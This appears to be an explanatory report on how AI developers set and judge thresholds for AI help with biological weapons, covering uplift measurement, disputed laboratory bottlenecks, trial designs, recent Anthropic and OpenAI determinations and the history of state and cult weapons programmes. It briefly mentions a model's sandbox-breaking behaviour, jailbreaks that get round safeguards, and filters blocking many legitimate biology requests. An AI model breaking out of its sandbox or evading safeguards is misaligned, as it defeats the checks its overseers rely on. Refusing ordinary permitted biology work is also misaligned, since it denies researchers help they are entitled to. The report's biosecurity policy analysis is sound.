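# Setting thresholds for AI biological uplift while experts disagree about the laboratory bottleneck

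## What uplift, a threshold and a bottleneck are

AI biological uplift is the help that an AI model gives a person with a biological task, beyond what that person could do with the internet alone. The term comes up mostly in discussions of misuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned a great deal of biology, and the same answer may help a student with a failed experiment or somebody who wants to make a weapon. Several companies that build these models have therefore promised stronger safeguards once a model gives people enough help towards making a biological weapon. How much help is enough depends on what stops would-be attackers now, and experts disagree about that. Some think attackers mainly lack information, while others think they lack hands-on skill or a laboratory to work in.

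### Uplift, base rate and control group

Uplift is a comparison, so measuring it takes two groups. Researchers give one group the internet and an AI model, and give the other, the control group, the internet only. The share of the control group that succeeds is the base rate. Suppose that 5% of the control group finish a task and 25% of the people with the model do. As a ratio, uplift is 25 divided by 5, or fivefold. As a difference, it is 25 minus 5, or 20 percentage points. The two figures come apart as soon as the base rate moves:

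| Base rate | Success with AI | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 points |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 20 points |
| 90% | 100% | 1.1 | 10 points |

So a "fivefold" increase in the success rate can mean one extra success for every five people who try, or one for every 250. Anyone worried about the number of attacks should probably look first at the difference between the two success rates, since multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio becomes erratic when the base rate is close to zero, and it is undefined when everyone in the control group fails.

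A high base rate causes the opposite problem, because if nine people in ten succeed without the model, it has hardly any room to help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) warn that a trial on such a task will miss uplift even where it exists. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish.

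Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of proposed standards from 2026, contrasts four usages. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it for weapons risks without a methodological definition. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement, although a model that gives confident wrong answers could leave people worse off than if they had used the internet.

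Even under one definition of uplift, the baseline for comparison can vary. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, one of whom pointed out that a control group always has some technology available. In the trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection compared its model with a rival AI model rather than with the internet. A tie between two models would not show whether both help a great deal.

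*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard from 2025, notes that participants in a control group can open a commercial chatbot after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug on their own. If the chatbot helps the control group, the base rate rises and the measured uplift shrinks.

A novice broadly has little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but each study sets its own criteria, so a result for one study's novices may not hold for another's. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required participants in the biological part of their study to have passed at least one college course in the life sciences, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree. The Los Alamos researchers recruited laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle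 living cells, liquids and reagents. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific or technical training who could program.

### What a threshold commits a developer to

An uplift threshold is a level of AI help, stated in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. These safeguards are tighter security, to prevent theft of the model, and tighter control over its use. Developers usually set uplift thresholds in a frontier safety policy, alongside thresholds for other dangers such as cyberattacks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have such a policy.

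Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has since been replaced, the company could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were already in place. The first condition calls for a rule-out, a finding that the model is clearly below the threshold. Unusually, this puts the burden of proof on showing that the model falls short of the threshold. A small trial that detects no uplift is weak grounds for a rule-out, because it might have missed a real effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not have to show that a model had helped anyone towards a biological weapon before they added precautions in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they added them because they could no longer rule out that their models would give such help to people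 with little scientific knowledge.

The companies are largely free to revise these commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework, and by July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

Gupta and colleagues want developers to fix the threshold before the study starts, since otherwise nobody can tell what a result means. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, and that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model exceeds it. That last condition is hard to meet. Two biologists may accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether it brings anybody closer to a weapon, because they have different ideas about where people get stuck. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Amazon's threshold lacks a number, but putting a number on a threshold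 would not settle that disagreement.

### Three candidate bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step that most limits whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose someone who has never baked wants to make a decent loaf of bread. Without a recipe, they lack information, such as how much yeast to use or how hot the oven should be. A book or a chatbot can supply that in a minute. With the recipe, their first loaf may still be dense, because "knead until smooth" means little to someone who has never felt smooth dough. They still lack tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a mentor. Even a skilled baker with an excellent recipe can't make bread without an oven and flour. In biology, the equivalent of the oven and flour is access to a laboratory, with its instruments and reagents.

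A baker can find the bottleneck by changing one thing and counting the good loaves. If a better recipe produces many more of them, information was the bottleneck. If the loaves are as bad as before, something else is.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters for uplift. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, imagines a project of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all seven work is about 0.8%. If an AI model made one step certain, the chance would rise to about 1.6%, which is a twofold uplift and also less than one percentage point. Now make the chain uneven, with six steps at 90% and one at 1%. The whole succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Perfect help with all six easy steps lifts that only to 1%, while raising the hard step to 50% lifts it to about 27%. In such a chain nearly everything depends on whether AI helps with the one hard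 step. (The sums assume that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. A baker who can throw out a bad dough and start again has better odds, and so does a patient attacker.)

The clearest statements of the worry about information are in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that a powerful AI in effect makes its intelligence available to malicious people of average ability. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, sees a stark difference between getting the whole answer by typing a question and having to hunt for the pieces, probably without success. Neither claims that information is the only obstacle, but their concern has most force if many people lack knowledge and little else. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper, gives the standard reply that information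 is one part of a chain and that harm also requires physical work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. They regard ordinary laboratory equipment and reagents as within reach of people with modest means. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, likewise told Hindustan Times that the work is less simple than it looks on paper. The article adds that a textbook alone cannot teach someone to see why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. Others reply that the barrier of tacit skill is overstated. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) present this argument alongside the laboratory evidence for it.

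Fewer of these sources argue outright that access to facilities and materials is the bottleneck. Olvera names both among the main hurdles but gives unwritten know-how as much weight. Chan and colleagues treat DNA manufacture as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical object. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a test of hazardous knowledge, reports a common objection to its method, that reagents and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. It answers that automation and outsourcing may loosen this constraint, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past material obstacles.

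One difficulty with this scheme is that the three bottlenecks can turn into one another. A model that describes in words how a procedure should feel converts some tacit knowledge into information. Laboratory robots, which *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) discusses, might do the handwork, and the remaining bottleneck would then be access to a robot. An expert's ranking of the three therefore applies only to a particular time and kind of attacker.

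No uplift study measures motive. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them. Part of the disagreement persists because outsiders cannot check the facts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks stays confidential to prevent misuse.

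### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Anybody with access can rerun a benchmark on each new model, so benchmarks are good for tracking trends. But they have no human participants, so a high score shows what a model can answer, not whether a person would do better with its help. Active Site, a non-profit that ran the largest laboratory trial so far, compares this gap to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving. Experts also write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask.

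In a red-team study, people play the attacker to see what a model would contribute. Gupta and colleagues value the method because a single alarming success proves that something is possible. They also hold that red-teaming alone cannot show whether a model systematically helps non-experts as a population. Red-team studies and trials overlap somewhat, since RAND once randomly assigned its red teams to work with or without a model, which made the exercise a trial.

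In an in silico trial, people do biology tasks wholly on a computer, some with a model and others without. It measures how much the model helps people, often on hard problems. Participants in the *LLM Novice Uplift* trial had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Planning exercises can also be in silico trials. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model and then revise it with the model on a second day, while other groups wrote only once, with or without it. Comparing the first drafts gives what they call "generative" uplift, and comparing the first group's two drafts gives "revisionist" uplift. The second measure is less reliable because no group revised its plan without the model, so a second day's thought might account for some of the improvement.

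None of these participants does any hands-on laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that its own planning trial did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, or access to materials and equipment.

A wet-lab trial is the only one of the four methods that tests hands-on lab work. Active Site had 153 participants with minimal experience work alone on five tasks over eight weeks, and Los Alamos ran a pilot with ten people on a harmless task. Such trials are expensive, and slow enough that the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a study that finds no uplift on one pathway has not ruled out the others. A failure at the bench can also have several causes. SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts from the Active Site trial and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models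 often gave wrong advice. That is a failure of information, though many people would read the trial as evidence about skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report on the trial, suggests that more proficient users might have got more out of the models.

At Los Alamos, the organisers supplied the room, the equipment and every reagent. A trial set up this way removes the access bottleneck, so it also cannot show how much that bottleneck matters. In a planning exercise, people can describe how they would obtain what they need, but they don't have to obtain it.

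### Knowledge-based uplift and real uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Knowledge-based uplift is an improvement in what a person can describe or plan. Real uplift occurs when an AI system raises an untrained person's practical skill enough for them to carry out a complex technical task competently. Knowledge-based uplift can be large even when real uplift is zero, just as a baker can learn to explain gluten and still make bad bread. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. A fourfold gain on a screen-based task would be a different finding from a fourfold gain in laboratory work.

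The Los Alamos researchers go further and call uplift itself poorly defined until somebody specifies an attacker, with a motive and resources. Anyone who writes a threshold also chooses an attacker, whether or not they say so. A threshold based on how well a model answers questions makes sense if people mainly lack information. If they lack skill, the same threshold will be crossed too early, and a developer would do better to wait for signs of real uplift. If they lack a laboratory, even real uplift among people given a lab to work in may change little outside it, at least until labs become easier to access. So before anyone can judge whether a threshold is too high or too low, they need to work out which assumption about the bottleneck would justify it.

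## How AI developers word their biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds. The lower one roughly covers helping people with modest training make weapons that already exist, and the higher one covers new weapons or new routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold of this general kind, called a CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level. Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a model could help somebody do, without giving a number, so they then have to decide which test results would show that the description is true.

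### Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets the lower threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so an engineer with no experience in a biology laboratory would qualify. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

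Most of the difficulty comes from the word "significantly". Anthropic does not state what the help is compared with, or whether raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would be enough. It is also unclear which stages of the work count. The policy covers everything from obtaining a weapon to using it, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises CB-1 as meaningful help with synthesising a known weapon. A model that gave excellent advice on planning but poor advice on laboratory work might meet the policy's definition but not the system card's.

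The higher threshold, CB-2, is much more specific. It applies to AI that can stand in for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. More exactly, a well-resourced team could use the model to do work, from design through to release, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes pin down several of these terms:

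- a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes;
- "a small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds;
- the weapons in question could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse;
- "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The last footnote, which has no equivalent in CB-1, fixes the baseline at 2023. If the comparison were instead with whatever AI is available today, each new model would face a stronger baseline, and measured uplift could stay small while the total help from AI kept growing.

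CB-2 is also the only one of Anthropic's two thresholds with an explicit bottleneck, which is expertise. Its wording excludes the access bottleneck by assuming a team that already has money and trained staff. If such teams mostly fail because they lack facilities or materials, a model could replace the specialist and the team would still have no weapon.

Anthropic has changed whom its upper threshold describes. In March 2025, according to its version history, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes. The wording later centred on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic replaced that with the present wording about specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers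 this a clarification rather than a change of substance.

The wording of a threshold can affect whether a model crosses it. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and also that the model did not cross CB-2. These statements would be hard to reconcile if the threshold were about assisting expert-backed teams. They are consistent if it is about replacing a world-class specialist, since a model can speed up a capable team a good deal without replacing the specialist the team lacks.

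At CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These include software that screens conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, whose wording describes a possible pandemic, it would extend protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry do considerably more at CB-2, including security against much stronger thieves, but Anthropic declines to promise this unilaterally, so its firm commitment is mostly to extend existing safeguards.

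### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. These general definitions cover cyberattacks as well as biology. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes High capability in biology and chemistry as enabling novices to create biological or chemical threats.

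OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, but adds that such barriers are not absolute. It says a model might help both highly skilled actors and people with minimal expertise who want to recreate a known threat. OpenAI seems to think that limited access slows people down without stopping all of them, so extra knowledge would still lead to some extra attacks.

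OpenAI's thresholds carry stricter consequences than Anthropic's, at least on paper. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Misjudging whether a model has reached Critical could therefore stop a training programme unnecessarily, or let one continue that should have stopped.

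OpenAI may soon replace this text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra, its most powerful model, came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In late October, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version.

The table sets the four thresholds side by side. The last column is an inference from the wording, except in the case of CB-2.

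| Threshold | Who gets the help | Outcome | Comparison | Bottleneck taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Creating or obtaining a known weapon, and deploying it | None stated | Information or skill; access is within reach |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team with trained scientists | A new weapon with effects like COVID-19's or worse | The same team with the best AI of 2023 | Rare expertise |
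| OpenAI High | Novices | Creating a biological or chemical threat | Existing pathways to harm | Information or skill; access is a partial barrier |
| OpenAI Critical | Not stated in the general definition | An unprecedented new pathway to severe harm | Existing pathways to harm | Not stated in the general definition |

Both lower thresholds describe someone who has too little knowledge or practice but could get into a laboratory, so they fit poorly with the view that lack of access stops nearly everyone.

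### Turning the words into a test

To test whether a model can "significantly help" someone, a developer has to choose a proxy task, score the model or its users on it, and decide which score would be alarming. OpenAI does this with what it calls indicative thresholds, and a release in October 2026 shows how many small decisions they involve.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations in the life sciences. One of OpenAI's tests of the model covers knowledge of biological risks, and the indicative threshold for High on that test is 80%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, because safety training may make a model refuse questions it could answer, and the score rose to 85.0%.

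The second calculation makes sense, as a comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows. The two models have the same weights, the internal numbers that determine how a model works, so presumably they know the same biology. Yet Astra scored only 63.3% without the adjustment. It refused 29.2% of the questions, against 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6. A raw score therefore measures willingness as well as knowledge, and anyone who sets a cut-off must also decide how to mark a refusal. (Marking them all as correct probably overstates what the model knows, which is a sensible direction for the error if the aim is to avoid missing a danger.)

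After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the indicative thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High. A definition about novices and biological threats does not specify whether passing three is enough, or whether passing one would have been. OpenAI warns that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm. On the same day, it corrected Astra's result on a different biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search in the original run and the comparison models had not. If there had been a cut-off at 60%, that correction alone would have changed whether Astra passed.

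Anthropic used to fix its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It explains in the policy's changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks or be overly conservative compared with the actual threshold of concern. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a required sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability because it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Since then it has made an overall case from many kinds of evidence, and it states in the current policy that it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

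The evidence for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was mixed in this way. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and several biology benchmarks. Whoever assesses the evidence then has to weigh uplift ratios from the trials against benchmark scores, with no way to convert one into the other.

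Developers sometimes introduce new tests before anyone knows which results should cause concern. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which the model had to do several weeks' worth of laboratory work on harmless organisms without human steering. The simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this task. The test is closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but without a threshold a developer would not know how to act on the score.

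### The "cannot rule out" decisions of 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold before releasing it with ordinary safeguards. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. This was the first prominent case of a developer strengthening safeguards because of uncertainty.

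A small trial can easily leave a developer unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Take a hypothetical trial with ten people in each group, in which two succeed with the internet alone and four succeed with a model. The measured uplift is twofold, but with so few people, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 8.6. The result is therefore compatible with a model that halves people's chances and with one that multiplies them eightfold. If the threshold were a fivefold increase, this trial could not show whether the model had crossed it. A policy that requires developers to rule out a crossing would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

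Unnecessary safeguards block legitimate biologists and take money and staff time, but leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a catastrophe. If the second harm is far greater than the first, it is reasonable to add safeguards even when the probability that they are needed is fairly small, without first settling the dispute about bottlenecks.

Anthropic's assumptions about attackers also favour caution. In a May 2025 revision, the company said its scenarios for the lower threshold involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, most likely because someone has found a general way round the safeguards. With so many users, its concern can be justified even if the typical user would still fail.

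OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, as High in biology. It had already announced that it expected coming models to reach that level. According to Hindustan Times, results on SecureBio's virology test, a written benchmark, influenced the companies' decisions. Active Site's large wet-lab trial did not appear until February 2026, so the companies acted on evidence about what models know, with very little evidence about what people could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

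### The determinations of 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved on to the upper thresholds. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. Even treating the model as CB-1 was apparently still a precaution. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons.

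On 1 September Anthropic was more definite about the lower threshold. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, it wrote that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. It again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, got the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Later that month Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5.

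An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but its reviewers think the evidence is thinner than it should be. The case rests mostly on red-team studies in which the model failed to show good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Those studies used subjective grading and may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. It had also not published a third-party check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had sought one for other risks.

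The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, on modeling and designing RNA sequences, understated what the model can do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of software tool use and one million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. They want Anthropic either to raise the model's token limit or to show how its score changes as the limit rises. This is a fair request, because a low score can rule out a capability only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed.

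In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold and acted as if it had. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but its official answer was that the model had not. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports a critic's argument that gaps in measurement create a structural bias towards the verdict "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push uncertain cases towards caution. A change of approach partly explains the difference. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, notes that version 3 of the policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

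The criticism is somewhat weaker in practice because Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds, as gentic.news also notes. The CB-2 verdict therefore mainly changed the public record, which could matter a good deal later if regulators or other companies come to rely on such verdicts.

OpenAI's latest determinations follow the same pattern. It classed GPT-Rosalind-6 as High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry, though it treats the same model as Critical for cyberattacks. For GPT-6.2, in November, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards, using minimal, open-ended prompts. In the passage that Turner quotes, the experts concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. Their conclusion is relevant to whether a model could open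 up an unprecedented pathway, but it is the opinion of two people who used one style of prompting.

Anthropic's newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop is a rough indication of how much a threshold restricts people who are not attackers. Researchers who need more can apply for vetted access to Mythos.

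### Is the wording too vague?

AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried, and none would have succeeded without AI, the model would reach High on the first reading once one person succeeded, and on the second only once all of them did. No laboratory trial of a realistic size could detect a success rate as low as 0.01%, and waiting until every novice could succeed would be far too late. OpenAI presumably intends something in between, but readers can't work out what from the indicative thresholds, because a score of 80% on a knowledge test doesn't mean that 80% of novices could create a threat.

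CB-1 has the same gap, because "significantly" could refer to the share of people who succeed, how far they get or how much time they save. CB-2 is more specific, since its footnotes describe the kind of team and the scale of harm Anthropic has in mind. It is still hard to measure, because no one can ethically run the experiment, and deciding whether a model is as good as a leading specialist still depends on the opinion of other specialists.

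Anthropic accepts much of this. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected, and *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* (2026) reports that the company sees growing uncertainty in measuring them, particularly in biology. In its defence, Anthropic argues that precision would be false at this stage, because a detailed test written today may be out of date in a year, and a model could pass or fail it for reasons that have little to do with weapons. The company hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

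Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy a drawback of flexibility, that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. That would take the final judgment away from the company with a product to sell, though the third parties would still need to decide what "significantly" means.

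## Tacit knowledge and the history of weapons programmes

How far a chatbot can help a person with a basic technical background depends partly on whether words can fill the gaps in that person's knowledge. People who doubt that words can do this usually appeal to tacit knowledge. Much of their evidence is historical. Several governments and one wealthy cult tried to make biological weapons, with far more staff and money than a lone attacker would have, and mostly got poor results. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied on behalf of SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that policymakers risk relying too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

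### What tacit knowledge is

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to two writers. In 1945 the economist Friedrich von Hayek argued that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge that they often can't fully put into words. In 1966 Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. The sociologist Harry Collins later defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that people either have not made explicit or cannot make explicit. This distinction matters here because a chatbot might work out something that nobody has written down, but if it produces only text, it can't pass on something that nobody can write down.

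Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which he also called weak, medium and strong. Jia and colleagues divide it similarly into weak, somatic and communal kinds, following earlier research.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere obscure, but usually goes unstated. A baker may know that a recipe works only with one brand of flour and never think to mention it. Scientists routinely leave out such details. Hunt's *Inventing the Methods Section* gives the brand of plastic tube as a laboratory example. It also cites a 2021 finding by the Center for Open Science, which could not have designed a repeat of any of the 193 cancer experiments it examined without asking the original researchers for clarification.

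Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. Nature (2014), in an editorial, calls riding a bicycle the classic case.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to people who work together. In a restaurant kitchen, the cooks know when to start each dish so that a whole table's food is ready at once, though no one cook could explain how they do it. If they all leave for different restaurants, each keeps their own skills, but the timing is lost.

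Researchers disagree about how much communal knowledge one person can learn. Jia and colleagues say that communal knowledge can in principle also be weak or somatic, which suggests that one person could learn at least some of it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know, and that no individual can possess all the forms of knowledge that a weapon requires. In her view, a lone attacker would lack some of that knowledge however much they practised alone.

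### The case from the weapons programmes

The fullest version of the historical argument is *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, searched archives and did two years of field work in Kazakhstan. The book compares five programmes: the large American and Soviet ones, and the smaller covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. She argues first that living organisms react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so those who work with them need to know more than a written procedure contains.

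In a more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet case in which a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there made no progress until scientists who had done the work before came from the institute to work beside them. The visit closed the gaps in knowledge, but the site needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to its own equipment, staff and conditions. It took five years in all to achieve production, and the result differed from the original design.

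The other programmes look broadly similar. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, summarise her account of the American programme: after almost three decades it had a complete system for research, production and testing, but no weapon that suited the military's needs. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge* (2026), adds that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet one of its attempted attacks harmed nobody. She attributes this to inexperience with the particular steps involved. That fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, summarised in George Mason University's (2024) introduction to a podcast with her, that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily become expertise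 in weapons.

Civilian research shows how much a publication can leave out. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, repeats her example of a 2012 virology study in *Science* that alarmed security experts, who feared terrorists would copy it. The team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out, but the article was eight pages long.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, reaches related but slightly more cautious conclusions. Her 2013 book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, criticises analysts who concentrate on technology and neglect the people and institutions around it. But her paper *Bioweapons proliferation* calls existing ideas about tacit knowledge insufficient for assessing the threat or designing particular policies. An article on the CIA's website likewise describes it as an open question which specific knowledge, skills and conditions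 make weapons development possible.

### Failures of skill and failures of management

Many of the programmes had terrible managers, and if that is why they failed, their history can't show that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself argues, in a 2012 article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, that success depends on how a programme organises and manages its work, and that secrecy does harm by restricting the spread of knowledge. The three smaller programmes chose people for loyalty rather than scientific ability, and fear and violence distorted their decisions.

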